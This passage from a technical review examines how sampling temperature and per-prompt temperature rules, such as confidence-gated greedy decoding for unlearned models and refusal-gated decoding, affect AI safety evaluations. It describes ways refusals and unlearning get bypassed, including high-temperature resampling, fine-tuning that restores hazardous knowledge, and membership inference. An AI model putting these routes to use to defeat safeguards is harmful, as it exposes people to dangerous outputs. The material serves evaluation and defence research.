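Chen and colleagues compare pass@k to picking the best of k answers with an oracle that knows the unit tests. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training, solved 37.7% of the problems with one answer each, and 77.5% when the team used the unit tests to pick from 100 answers. When the team instead picked the answer whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, Codex-S solved 44.5%, an increase about a sixth as large.

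The model's own certainty may be even less useful for identifying the rare successes that concern a safety tester. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's correct answers to easy problems tended to have lower entropy than its wrong ones, but this difference was no longer reliable on a hard problem with only 2 correct answers among 1,024. Majority voting would fail too, because an answer that appears twice in 1,024 attempts is very unlikely to be the most common.

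Whether pass@k matches a real threat depends on what an attacker can check. Someone trying to break into a computer system may be able to run each proposed attack on a private copy of the software and easily discard the failures, so pass@k with a large k is a realistic measure. For someone following instructions to produce a dangerous pathogen, each check could take weeks of laboratory work, and a failed attempt might not reveal which step was wrong. The relevant k is the number of answers the attacker could feasibly check. If the attacker cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, pass@1 is the better measure, even if the model would produce a correct answer in a thousand tries.

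## Trials of rules that set the temperature for each prompt

Most per-prompt temperature rules are meant to control what users receive, not to help testers find rare answers. The two that concern safety switch some prompts to greedy decoding. Scholten and colleagues do this when an unlearned model is very confident in its answer, so that sampling does not bring back forgotten facts. Howard and colleagues do it when a model's greedy answer is a refusal, so that a high temperature does not replace the refusal with another response. Howard and colleagues tested their rule on thousands of prompts, but Scholten and colleagues report no separate result for theirs.

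### Training an unlearned model to be more certain

The method of Scholten and colleagues combines a training step with a sampling rule. The training step lowers the model's entropy, H, on the forget set:

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

H is zero when one token has all the probability. The team averages H over every step of an answer and adds the result to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

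loss = unlearning loss + λ_f × (average entropy on the forget set) + λ_r × (average entropy on the retain set)

The weight λ_f is positive, so training makes answers about the forgotten material less varied. The weight λ_r is slightly negative, which rewards variety on everything else. The unlearning loss can come from any existing method, and the team used NPO.

In the four-token Harry Potter example, H is 0.66 at T = 1. If training raised "Sam" from 72% to 99% and the other tokens kept their proportions, H would fall to 0.06 and "Ron" would drop from 1.3% to 0.05%. But H would be just as low if "Ron" and "Sam" swapped probabilities. The entropy term doesn't depend on which answer becomes certain, so the unlearning loss has to keep that answer from being the forgotten fact.

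This limits what the main result shows. As the team increased λ_f, the spread of leakage scores across sampled answers approached zero on two versions of TOFU, in which the model had to forget 5% or 10% of the data. Scholten and colleagues conclude that this eliminates the risk of leakage during sampling. But a spread of zero only means that every answer gets the same score, which would also be true of a model that always stated the forgotten fact. The greedy scores on the 10% version are somewhat reassuring, because the average overlap with the correct answers (ROUGE-L) was 0.20 with the full method and 0.22 with NPO alone, so the answers that became certain were no closer to the truth on average.

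The team checked whether other answers stayed varied, using two sets of TOFU questions not used in training, about real authors and world facts. They measured how much sampled answers to the same question overlapped in wording. With λ_f at 1, answers became more diverse as λ_r became more negative, and eventually more diverse than those of the plain NPO model.

The effect on TOFU's utility score, a measure of how well the model still answers other questions, was mostly small. The table shows the scores without the retain-set term.

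| Weight λ_f | Forget 10% | Forget 5% | Forget 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain NPO) | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.499 |
| 0.125 | 0.488 | 0.491 | 0.503 |
| 0.25 | 0.488 | 0.487 | 0.512 |
| 0.5 | 0.492 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.492 | 0.469 | 0.492 |

With λ_f at 1 and the retain-set term added, utility on the 1% version ranged from 0.490 to 0.509. The paper lists one setting for this version twice (λ_f = 1 and λ_r = 0), with scores of 0.492 and 0.496, so gaps of a few thousandths probably mean little. Scholten and colleagues see no consistent harm to utility. Most of the table fits that reading, although the fall to 0.469 is harder to dismiss.

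Reisizadeh and colleagues object to the approach itself because they think successful unlearning should keep answers varied while ensuring that the model never samples the sensitive tokens. Answers that are nearly identical only on the forgotten material could also reveal what the developers tried to remove. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block and Shakkottai, 2026) does the opposite, flattening the model's most confident predictions before using a classifier to steer it away from the forget set.

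### Switching to greedy decoding above a confidence threshold

After the training step, the model should be more certain about forgotten material than about other subjects. The sampling rule uses that difference. It averages the top token's probability over the m steps of a response to get the confidence, c:

c = (1/m) Σ_t max_i p_t(i)

The rule sets T to 0 if c is above 0.9. In conference slides, Scholten and colleagues say the rule is meant for "preventing tail events". Lowering the temperature for every prompt would also reduce leaks, but it would make all answers less varied, including those about unrelated subjects.

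Scholten and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.9 because the average confidence of all their models stayed well below it during training, so the rule should not affect most ordinary prompts. Their choice does not show how often confidence exceeds 0.9 on forget-set questions, or whether a threshold of 0.85 or 0.95 would reduce leakage more. They say the rule had a negligible effect on diversity at 0.9, but that would also be true if it rarely took effect.

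The description leaves open which text the rule uses to calculate confidence. The paper refers to "the current generation", which has at least three possible meanings:

- The software could write a greedy draft, measure its confidence and then decide how to produce the real answer. Every sample for a prompt would then get the same temperature, at the cost of generating some answers twice.
- It could measure a sampled answer and replace it with a greedy one if confidence is high. Different samples for the same prompt could then get different treatment.
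- It could keep a running average and switch to greedy decoding partway through. The first few tokens would still come from ordinary sampling, and one early token can be enough to start a leak.

Averaging can also hide the model's uncertainty about the one word that matters. Suppose an answer has 19 routine tokens with a top probability of 0.99 and one token, a name, with a top probability of 0.45. The average is 0.96, so the rule applies even though the model is unsure of the name. Applying it prevents a leak if the forgotten name is the model's second choice, but guarantees one if it is the first. An answer with many interchangeable filler words could average below 0.9 and still be sampled, even if the model is nearly certain of the name.

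The team used a top-p of 0.9 for all samples, which makes the rule's contribution harder to judge. When the top token has a probability of at least 0.9, this setting removes every other token, so sampling is greedy with or without the rule. The rule can change only the less certain steps, and in a response with average confidence above 0.9, many steps are likely to be greedy already.

No table or figure caption in the paper compares the method with and without the temperature rule. The ablations, which vary one part of the method at a time, change the entropy weights. One figure varies the temperature, but for all prompts together. In the README published with their code, Scholten and colleagues direct readers to the entropy loss and do not mention the temperature rule. The reported reduction in leakage is therefore for the combined method, and these results do not show how much of it the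 temperature rule caused.

### An independent test of the entropy loss

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested the entropy loss without the temperature rule, under the name NPO+ENT. They used the version of TOFU in which the model must forget 20 authors, and sampled every answer at T = 1 without truncation. The sampled columns show leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing of k answers.

| Model | Greedy leak rate | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 | Retain set |
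|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.190 | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| NPO+ENT | 0.252 | 0.246 | 0.589 | 0.764 | 0.377 |

The model with the entropy loss leaked more at every k. The gap at k = 128 is only 0.019, about twice what sampling noise would typically produce. This estimate of the noise comes from the spread the team found when it repeated the evaluation of another model 25 times. The gap of 0.040 at k = 1 is far too large to be sampling noise, although a second training run might have given a different result.

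As k increased, leak@k rose by 0.518, almost as much as for plain NPO (0.539), so training evidently left the answers about as varied as before in this test. If the entropy loss had worked as intended, leak@k would barely have risen, because 128 nearly identical answers reveal little more than one. The greedy leak rate was also higher, meaning that the forgotten fact was the model's top answer more often, and making the model more certain cannot prevent leaks on those questions.

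The test differed from the original in many ways.

| | Scholten and colleagues | Reisizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Phi-1.5 | Llama-3.2-1B |
| Leakage score | Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | Whether the answer implies the correct one |
| Top-p | 0.9 | 1 (no truncation) |
| Temperature | Not stated | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| NPO's β | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Entropy term on the retain set | Optional, with a negative weight | None listed |
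| Temperature rule | Part of the method | Absent |

Two of these differences would weaken the training. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, was ten times smaller, and β was higher. A higher β makes NPO's push against a forgotten answer fade faster as the model becomes less likely to give that answer. Once the answer's probability has fallen to a thousandth of its starting value, NPO's loss formula implies that the push is 83% as strong as at the start with β = 0.05, but 6% as strong with β = 0.5. Weaker training could explain both the higher leakage and the persistent variety.

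The extra leakage from NPO+ENT compared with plain NPO may not come from the entropy term. In the paper's list of losses, NPO+ENT also includes a term for the retain set, which plain NPO lacks. Training on retained material can help preserve the model's knowledge of TOFU in general, and this could explain the extra leakage.

The choice of score may also matter. ROUGE-L counts ordinary words shared with the correct answer, so less varied phrasing reduces the spread of scores even if the leaked facts stay the same. A score based only on whether the fact appears would not show that improvement. The original test also used a top-p of 0.9, which would make any method look safer than it does without truncation.

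This result is evidence against relying on the entropy loss alone, but it does not test the temperature rule, which could have made a large difference. Under greedy decoding, leak@k equals the greedy leak rate for all k. If the rule had applied to every question, NPO+ENT's leak@128 would have been about 0.25 instead of 0.764. Plain NPO with greedy decoding for every question would have done better, at 0.19. Showing that the full method is worthwhile would require comparing NPO and NPO+ENT, each with and without the rule, and reporting how many questions in the forget and retain sets crossed the threshold.

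### How refusal-gated decoding works

A high temperature gives writers and other users more varied text, but it also makes models less consistent in refusing. Howard and colleagues designed refusal-gated decoding (RGD) to keep the variety without losing the refusals. It works in four steps:

1. The model begins a greedy answer to the prompt. After each of the first three tokens, the software compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. "I" passes, because it could become "I cannot".
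2. If the text no longer matches any opening, the software discards it and samples a new answer from the original prompt at the high temperature.
3. If the text still matches after three tokens, greedy decoding continues, up to 128 tokens in the experiments.
4. If the text matches to the end, the user receives this greedy refusal. If it stops matching along the way, the software discards it and samples as in step 2.

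In effect, the rule sets T to 0 for prompts that the model refuses and leaves the temperature unchanged for the rest. The draft never becomes part of a sampled answer, and the decision depends only on the prompt, so the output distribution for any prompt the gate releases is the same as under ordinary high-temperature sampling.

The wording of refusals differs by model, so the team calibrated the list of refusal openings for each one. They gave each model 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and collected one greedy answer and ten answers at T = 1 for each prompt. A judge called WildGuard labelled the answers. The software then took the refusals that a standard list had missed and searched them for openings of 4 to 12 tokens. It kept an opening only if at least 98% of the answers that matched it were refusals, and checked the candidates against answers to another 500 prompts. This added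 between 2 openings (for Qwen2.5-7B) and 20 (for Gemma-4-E2B). None of these prompts appeared in the final test.

Refusals are easier to recognise when the draft is decoded greedily. Of the 91 harmful JailbreakBench requests that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, 87 got an answer that began "I'm sorry, but I". Sampled refusals are more varied. On harmful prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, the share of samples with a recognisable refusal opening fell from 72.5% at T = 1 to 47.3% at T = 2, although coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. A rule that looked for stock phrases in the sampled text would therefore be less reliable at high temperatures, where it would be most useful.

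### Results on seven models

The test covered 2,650 prompts from three benchmarks, with 1,300 labeled as prompts to refuse and 1,350 as prompts to answer. Howard and colleagues ran seven models at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2, with ten random seeds at each. Three language models judged the responses by majority vote, and a separate detector identified incoherent text, which did not count as a preserved refusal.

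At T = 2, direct sampling preserved an average of 91.9% of the refusals made under greedy decoding, and RGD preserved 98.3%. Direct sampling's lowest rate was 84.0%, with Qwen3.8-27B on the WildJailbreak benchmark, where RGD preserved 96.1%. RGD's advantage is clearer when a user can ask repeatedly. For prompts refused under greedy decoding, the table shows the share that produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples.

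| Model | Direct, T = 1 | Direct, T = 2 | RGD, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

Every model had fewer of these prompts under RGD at T = 2 than under direct sampling at T = 1. The non-refusals under direct sampling were also concentrated in certain prompts. If Qwen2.5-7B's 6.2% rate of non-refusals applied equally to every prompt, about 47% of prompts would have at least one non-refusal in ten samples, but 25% did.

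These figures do not measure harm, because a non-refusal can be harmless and some of the prompts refused under greedy decoding were harmless requests that the model should have answered. RGD and its variant described below raised the refusal rate on prompts that the benchmarks expect models to refuse by 0.4 to 10.9 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. They also lowered the answer rate on prompts that the benchmarks treat as legitimate by 0.2 to 8.1 points. Direct sampling sometimes answers a harmless prompt that greedy decoding refuses, and RGD removes that chance.

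The gains also depend on a high temperature. At T = 1, direct sampling already preserved 98.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's greedy refusals on WildJailbreak, and RGD raised this to 99.0%. In a pilot at T = 2 with the model's default truncation, a top-p of 0.9, the detector marked 99.97% of its answers as incoherent, so the team switched it to another truncation method, p-less sampling. The other six models used the truncation settings their developers ship or recommend.

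### Other ways to decide which prompts get greedy decoding

A simpler alternative is to write a complete greedy answer, check whether it is a refusal and sample only if it isn't. This preserved as many refusals as RGD, but nearly doubled the median response time for prompts that the model did not refuse. RGD increased that time by 2.2% to 4.3%, because most of its drafts stop after a few tokens.

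Howard and colleagues also tried classifiers that look only at the prompt and switch to greedy decoding if it seems harmful. Two of them, LlamaGuard-4 and Shieldstral, are separate language models. The third, TPC, uses the internal activations of the model that will answer, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. Shieldstral and TPC preserved about as many refusals as RGD, but they also switched many prompts that the model would have answered, because a prompt can look harmful to a classifier even when the model has no tendency to refuse it. On JailbreakBench, where harmful requests have harmless counterparts on similar subjects, TPC left as few as 23% of the prompts that the model would have answered on ordinary sampling. RGD left at least 98.1% on every benchmark.

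A variant called RGD-residual instead uses a small classifier to predict whether the model will refuse. The classifier uses an activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. If a refusal looks very unlikely, the software samples immediately, without a draft. If a refusal looks very likely, it returns the greedy answer even when the opening is not on the list. The team trained the classifier on 1,000 prompts and set its thresholds on another 500, allowing at most 0.5% of refusals to skip the check. The classifier scored between 0.992 and 0.996 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

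RGD-residual preserved a similar share of refusals and added at most 0.5% to the median response time. For six of the models, however, the team calculated the activations in advance, so the measured delay excludes the time taken to read them. On Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier ran as part of normal processing, and the delay was still only about 0.2%.

The team also tested a looser gate on Llama-3.1-8B. When the top token did not fit a refusal, this version kept going if refusal-like alternatives had at least 5% of the probability. The looser gate raised the share of refusals preserved on WildJailbreak from 98.5% to 99.3% at T = 2. On JailbreakBench, where RGD already preserved every refusal, the looser gate cut agreement with the benchmark's expected behaviour from 89.4% to 84.0%.

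### Refusals that the gate misses

The gate preserves only the refusals it detects. At T = 2, the share of greedy refusals it missed ranged from 2.5% for Llama-3.1-8B to 20.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. When the gate misses a refusal, the prompt goes to ordinary sampling, where the model usually refuses anyway.

| Model | Refusals the gate missed | Non-refusals among those samples | Refusals lost overall |
|---|---|---|---|
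| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3% | 20.6% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 28.5% | 3.1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 8.2% | 36.8% | 3.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2.7% | 29.3% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5% | 40.4% | 1.1% |

The overall loss is roughly the product of the other two columns, so a good list of openings matters most for a model like Llama-3.1-8B, which often fails to refuse again after the gate misses.

Howard and colleagues examined 715 greedy refusals that the gate had missed at least once. About 37% began by deflecting, for example by expressing sympathy or describing the assistant's purpose. Another 26% began by criticising the request or its premise, and 25% refused explicitly in wording that was not on the list. Only 31 started as if complying and refused later. Openings such as "I can help" could be added to the list to catch these, but they fail the 98% requirement because many real answers also begin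 that way.

The judges may also count too many answers as refusals. Three of the authors labelled 50 responses, half of which the panel of judges had called refusals. Their majority agreed with the panel on all 25 non-refusals but on only 20 of the 25 refusals. That is disagreement on 20% of the panel's refusals, though with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 39%. The three were split two to one on each of the five disputed responses, so these were borderline answers. This kind of error affects direct sampling and RGD alike, but it makes the absolute rates of preserved refusals too uncertain to justify the decimal places they are reported with.

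Howard and colleagues describe the protection as empirical, not guaranteed. It depends on the list of openings, the judges, and greedy decoding producing the same draft each time, which it occasionally did not. RGD does not stop a model from answering harmful prompts that it already answers under greedy decoding, and it preserves mistaken refusals as well as justified ones. Howard and colleagues leave it to the model's training or a separate moderation system to determine what to refuse.

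RGD returns the greedy answer only if it opens like a refusal. The confidence rule doesn't check the answer's content, so it would apply equally to a refusal, a forgotten fact and a harmful answer if the model's confidence were high enough. If the model's top answer is a leak, switching to greedy decoding makes the leak certain.

### Rules built for text quality

Other rules adjust the temperature to make text more accurate or more interesting. Entropy-based dynamic temperature recalculates T at every token from the spread of the model's probabilities. Where one token is clearly best, as in the middle of a sum, a low temperature avoids careless errors. Where many words would do, a higher temperature adds variety. One simple version moves T between a minimum and a maximum:

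T = T_min + (T_max − T_min) × H / H_max

H_max is the entropy when all tokens are equally likely. If temperature can range from 0.5 to 1.5, the rule sets T = 0.97 for the original four-token example, close to ordinary sampling at T = 1. After training raises "Sam" to 99%, the rule sets T = 0.54. This lowers the chance of "Ron" from about 1 in 2,100 at T = 1 to about 1 in 1.3 million. A rule meant to prevent careless errors can therefore hide rare answers most strongly where entropy is lowest. A designer could reverse the formula to search for rare answers, but the higher temperature would also make nonsense more likely. Some truncation methods, including p-less sampling, also use the shape of the distribution, but they keep T fixed and adjust how many tokens remain.

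Another approach is to train a small component that uses the model's activations to choose a temperature for the next token or the whole answer. Developers can train it by generating answers at several temperatures and rewarding the choices that lead to better answers. An answer that appears once in 10,000 samples has almost no effect on average quality, so good results on ordinary text are weak evidence of whether the component makes rare harmful answers more or less common. RGD-residual is a similar but more limited method, since its trained classifier helps to choose between greedy decoding and one preset temperature.

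### Comparing the rules

The access column below lists what someone needs to apply each rule. Adding the entropy loss also requires permission to retrain the model.

| Rule | Signal | Action | Access needed | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence rule (Scholten and colleagues) | Average probability of the top token is above 0.9 | Sets T to 0 | Token probabilities and control of decoding | Tested only together with the entropy loss |
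| RGD (Howard and colleagues) | Greedy draft opens like a refusal | Returns the greedy refusal, otherwise samples as usual | Control of decoding and a calibrated list of openings | Seven models, 2,650 prompts, three temperatures |
| RGD-residual (Howard and colleagues) | Activation at the end of the prompt, plus the draft when needed | Same as RGD | Activations and labelled training prompts | Same test, with activations calculated in advance for six models |
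| Prompt classifiers | Prompt looks harmful | Uses greedy decoding | A separate classifier, or activations for TPC | Same test; switched many prompts the model would have answered |
| Entropy-based temperature | Spread of probabilities at each token | Raises or lowers T at each token | Token probabilities and control of decoding | Designed for text quality; needs separate tests for rare outputs |
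| Learned temperature | Activations read by a trained component | Sets the predicted T | Activations and training data | Depends on the reward; needs separate tests for rare outputs |

If the service allows a temperature of zero, an outside tester who can only send prompts and read answers could imitate the basic form of RGD by requesting a greedy answer first. The confidence rule also requires token probabilities, and RGD-residual requires the model's activations, which companies that keep their weights private rarely share.

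All the rules in these safety trials lower the temperature for selected prompts or leave it unchanged. The results are therefore evidence about suppressing rare outputs. They give testers no reason to expect that raising the temperature for confident prompts would find more harmful answers or forgotten facts than a well-chosen fixed temperature would.

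## How a per-prompt temperature can distort an evaluation, and how to check it

A rule that switches some prompts to greedy decoding changes both what users receive and what a test can find. Each switched prompt gives the same answer every time, so a leak that would occasionally appear in ordinary sampling never does. A rule that searches for the most revealing temperature can instead overstate the leak rate, because it may select results that were high by chance. Researchers have measured some of these errors, but others are so far supported only by argument or arithmetic.

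### Greedy decoding can hide leaks

Suppose developers have trained a model to forget some material, and a tester has 100 prompts about it. At T = 1, the model leaks the material in 5% of samples for each prompt. Under greedy decoding, it doesn't leak the material for any of them. For each prompt, the chance of at least one leak in 64 samples at T = 1 is 1 − 0.95^64, or 96%.

The tester then turns on the confidence rule, which sets T to 0 when the model's average confidence is above 0.9. This example assumes that the software measures confidence on a greedy draft, so all samples for a prompt get the same temperature. If 80 of the prompts pass the threshold, the model repeats one clean answer 64 times for each of them, and only the other 20 can produce a leak. The share of prompts with a leak falls to 19%, although the model's weights have not changed.

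Next, the tester rewords the prompts without changing their meaning, and the model's confidence drops below the threshold on 40 of the 80. The share of prompts with a leak rises to 58%. The leak rate at T = 1 is still 5% for every prompt, so the whole increase comes from the temperature rule. A tester who didn't know how many prompts had crossed the threshold might conclude that rewording had undone the unlearning.

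| Test | Prompts at T = 0 | Average leak rate per sample | Prompts with a leak in 64 samples | Prompts with a leak in 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 5% | 96% | 100% |
| Rule, original wording | 80 | 1% | 19% | 20% |
| Rule, new wording | 40 | 3% | 58% | 60% |

Taking more samples does not solve the problem, as the last column shows. Statistical bounds don't either, because they hold only for the settings used to generate the answers.

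These numbers are invented, but Howard and colleagues measured a similar effect on refusals. Among the prompts that Gemma-4-E4B refuses under greedy decoding, the share with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten ordinary samples more than doubled between T = 1 and T = 2. With refusal-gated decoding (RGD), that share rose only from 4.8% to 5.9%. A tester who saw only the RGD results would conclude that temperature hardly affects this model's refusals.

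For the confidence rule, the masking effect is only argued, because Scholten and colleagues did not publish results with and without it.

### When the lower figure is correct

Whether 19% is an error depends on where the rule runs. If a company builds the rule into its product and users cannot switch it off, 19% is the correct result for someone who asks each question 64 times in its original wording. This figure applies to the deployed system but not to the model's weights, which the rule does not change.

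The weights may still hold material that the product no longer outputs, and a decoding rule does not stop further training from recovering it. Feng and colleagues cite an unlearned model that correctly answered 29.9% of a set of questions on hazardous biology. After further training on five samples from the retain set, it answered 62.4% correctly, close to the original model's 64.4%. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* also reports that a little further training is enough to restore behaviour that models seem to have lost.

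If the tester uses the rule only during testing, the 19% figure applies to neither the product nor the weights. The correct figure is 96% for a product that samples at T = 1 and zero for one that always decodes greedily. Reweighting can correct for some changes of temperature, but it cannot recover leaks from samples drawn at T = 0, because those samples contain no leaked answers.

Defenders of these rules can reply that a rule shipped to all users lowers the real risk, so a test without it exaggerates their risk. The reply is sound for the deployed system. In the example, the chance that a single question leaks falls from 5% to 1%, and even with the new wording it is only 3%. Howard and colleagues found a reduction in lost refusals on all seven of their models. They also argue that RGD enforces a policy the developers have already chosen, by keeping a high temperature from overriding it.

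The reply fails when users control the decoding. Howard and colleagues cite earlier work that disrupted the safety training of open-source models just by changing settings such as temperature. Anyone who downloads such a model can also leave out the rule. A company that releases its model's weights therefore cannot rely on a result obtained with the rule on, even if its own product always uses it.

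### Picking the best temperature can inflate a rate

A tester running a stress test might try several temperatures on each prompt and report the highest leak rate. Suppose a prompt's true leak rate is 5% at all five temperatures tried, and the tester draws 20 samples at each. On average, each temperature will produce one leak, but by chance some will produce two or three and others none. The highest of the five estimates will average about 11%, more than twice the true rate.

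Under the binomial distribution, the chance of at most one leak in 20 samples is 73.6%. The chance that all five temperatures produce at most one leak each is 0.736^5, or about 22%. In the other 78% of cases, at least one temperature has a measured leak rate of 10% or more.

Averaging over many prompts does not remove this bias, because the tester picks, for each prompt, a temperature whose estimate is high partly by chance. With 100 such prompts, the average would still be about 11%. If the tester used the same answers to choose one temperature for the whole set, each estimate would rest on 2,000 answers, and the highest estimate would average only 5.6%.

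Drawing 200 samples at each temperature instead of 20 would lower the per-prompt figure to about 7%. A solution that needs far fewer samples is to use the original 100 only to choose the temperature, then draw 20 new ones at that temperature and report only their result. In this example, the new samples would average 5%. If some temperatures really do produce more leaks, the new result will still reflect that, but chance variation in the original samples will no longer inflate it.

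The same error can make a safeguard look better than it is. If a developer tries five settings that each have a true leak rate of 5%, takes 20 samples at each, and reports the lowest estimate, the reported rate averages about 0.5%. Both examples of the error are calculations, and its size in a real evaluation depends on how many settings the tester tries and how many samples they take at each.

### When greedy decoding preserves a mistake

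In the masking example, the greedy answers were all clean. When a greedy answer is itself a leak or a harmful reply, the rule makes the model give it every time. The NPO model that Reisizadeh and colleagues tested on TOFU had similar average leak rates with greedy decoding and with sampling. Switching every question to greedy decoding would therefore barely change the average, but it would make some leaks certain and hide others. A tester who looked only at averages would miss both errors.

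This argument about leaks relies on results without a temperature rule, but Howard and colleagues measured the effect on mistaken refusals directly. One of their benchmarks includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Gemma-4-E4B answered the following share of them:

| Decoding | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 71.0% |
| Ordinary sampling at T = 2 | 76.6% |
| RGD at T = 2 | 68.5% |

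RGD's figure is lower than the other two because it keeps the refusals from greedy decoding and adds some new ones from sampling. A test that mixes temperatures can therefore produce a result that neither temperature would give alone.

### Comparisons between models

The same rule can give two models very different settings. Suppose that at T = 1, model A leaks in 5% of samples and model B in 2%. Out of 100 prompts, model A is confident enough to trigger the rule on 80, and model B on 20. Each prompt gets 64 samples, and no greedy answer leaks.

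| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rate per sample at T = 1 | 5% | 2% |
| Prompts with a leak, rule off | 96% | 73% |
| Prompts with a leak, rule on | 19% | 58% |

With the rule on, model A looks three times safer than the other model, although it leaks two and a half times as often at T = 1. The reversed ranking is correct for the products if both ship with the rule, but it is wrong as a comparison of how well the two unlearning methods work on the weights.

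The reversal is only a theoretical argument, but Howard and colleagues measured large differences between models in how often one rule takes effect. Of the JailbreakBench prompts that each model would have answered, the TPC classifier switched 61% to greedy decoding for Gemma-4-E4B and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Comparisons before and after unlearning face the same problem, because training can change a model's confidence. In the experiments by Scholten and colleagues, confidence rose considerably on the forget set during training but changed little on the retain set. A tester applying the confidence rule to both versions of a model could therefore use greedy decoding on more forget-set questions after training than before. Some of the apparent improvement would then come from the change in decoding.

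### Thresholds tuned on the test prompts

A threshold chosen on the test prompts can fit the peculiarities of those prompts and work less well on others. Howard and colleagues found a small effect of this kind. For Llama-3.1-8B, they set the threshold for skipping RGD-residual's refusal check so that no refusal among the tuning prompts skipped it. On those prompts, the shortcut appeared to have no downside.

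At T = 2, the variant gave at least one non-refusal in ten samples on 2.9% of the test prompts refused under greedy decoding, compared with 2.0% for basic RGD, a difference of about ten prompts out of 1,110. The shortcut was the only part of the variant in use for this model, so it probably caused most of the difference. Not all of the gap is due to overfitting, because some of the test prompts came from other benchmarks and a panel of judges replaced the single judge used for tuning. Results on the tuning prompts alone would not have shown the gap.

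### Repeated answers can reveal what a model has unlearned

A rule that makes answers unusually consistent on forgotten subjects could help an outsider identify those subjects. The outsider would ask each question ten times and look for identical answers. If the most likely complete answer to an ordinary question has probability 0.5, and every other answer is much less likely, all ten answers will match in about one of every 1,000 sets of ten. If the rule switches a question to greedy decoding, they will match almost every time.

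Identical answers alone are weak evidence that a question concerns forgotten material, since a model also answers simple sums the same way every time. The less often the rule affects ordinary questions, the stronger this evidence becomes, and Scholten and colleagues intend such effects to be rare.

The published detection studies look at detecting unlearning itself, so the extra risk from a temperature rule has been argued but not demonstrated. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell whether a model had undergone unlearning. The classifier was more than 90% accurate even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten material, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models.

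That accuracy depends on the unlearning method and on what the outsider can see. Paper Notes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a third-party summary of the study, reports that a classifier given only Zephyr-7B's answers to unrelated questions was 54% accurate after unlearning with RMU, close to guessing, but 99% to 100% accurate after NPO. It also reports that entropy and a related statistical measure identified individual forgotten items with over 70% accuracy. Scholten and colleagues propose a training step that lowers entropy on the forget set, which might strengthen this signal, but these studies didn't test that.

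An outsider may be able to learn that developers tried to remove a fact from a model without recovering the fact itself. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about tests that look only for retrievable knowledge. Across 258 models, its attacks identified examples from the forget set with up to 99% accuracy. Mou describes attacks based on the model's loss and on its gradients. Calculating gradients requires the weights, so someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model could not use the gradient-based attacks.

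The table sorts the distortions by their effect and by the strength of the evidence.

| Distortion | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding hides rare answers | Reported rate is too low for a system without the rule | Measured for refusals, argued for leaks under the confidence rule |
| Tester picks the best of several noisy estimates | Too high in a search for leaks, too low in a choice of safeguard | Argued from arithmetic |
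| Greedy decoding repeats a mistake | A frequent mistake becomes a constant one | Measured for mistaken refusals, argued for leaks and harmful answers |
| Models trigger the rule at different rates | Ranking can reverse | Different rates measured, reversal argued |
| Developer tunes the threshold on test prompts | Rule looks more reliable than it is | Small gap measured on one model, with other possible causes |
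| Answers become unusually consistent | Outsiders may identify forgotten subjects | Detection of unlearning measured, extra risk from the rule argued |

### A validation procedure

Testers can still use per-prompt temperatures despite these distortions, but they need evidence that the rule for setting them measures or achieves what it is supposed to. The following steps separate the effect of the rule from that of the model.

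1. Fix the rule before collecting test answers. The written plan should include the target quantity, the threshold, the text used to calculate confidence, the truncation settings, the number of samples and the judge. If any of these is still open, the tester can settle on the version that gives the most welcome result.

2. Tune the rule on separate prompts, and draw new answers for the final result. Separate prompts show whether the threshold works more widely, and new answers remove the bias from picking lucky estimates. The tester should also decide in advance when to abandon part of the rule. Howard and colleagues did this for the part of RGD-residual that can force a greedy refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, no threshold reached the required 98% precision, so they switched that part off.

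3. Sample the same prompts at T = 1 without truncation and without the rule. This brute-force comparison reflects the model's own probabilities and shows what the rule hides. The prompts that the rule switches to greedy decoding matter most here. In the masking example, 64 samples from each of the 80 switched prompts would contain about 256 leaks. If all 5,120 answers were clean instead, the upper bound on the average leak rate would be 0.09% at α = 0.01. Where the product uses other settings, the tester should run those without the rule as well.

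4. Run fixed-temperature and random-temperature controls with the same total number of samples. They show whether choosing a temperature for each prompt achieves anything that a simpler method would not.

5. Reword the prompts, and count how many cross the threshold. Running the new wordings with the rule off separates a real change in the model's behaviour from a change in how often the rule applies. In the masking example, the result without the rule is 96% for both wordings, which shows that the rule caused the jump from 19% to 58%.

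6. Report the results with the rule on and off, and the number of prompts at each temperature. A reader who sees 19%, 96% and "80 prompts at T = 0" can work out what happened. The 19% alone could come from a safe model or from a rule that hides an unsafe one.

### Fixed and random controls

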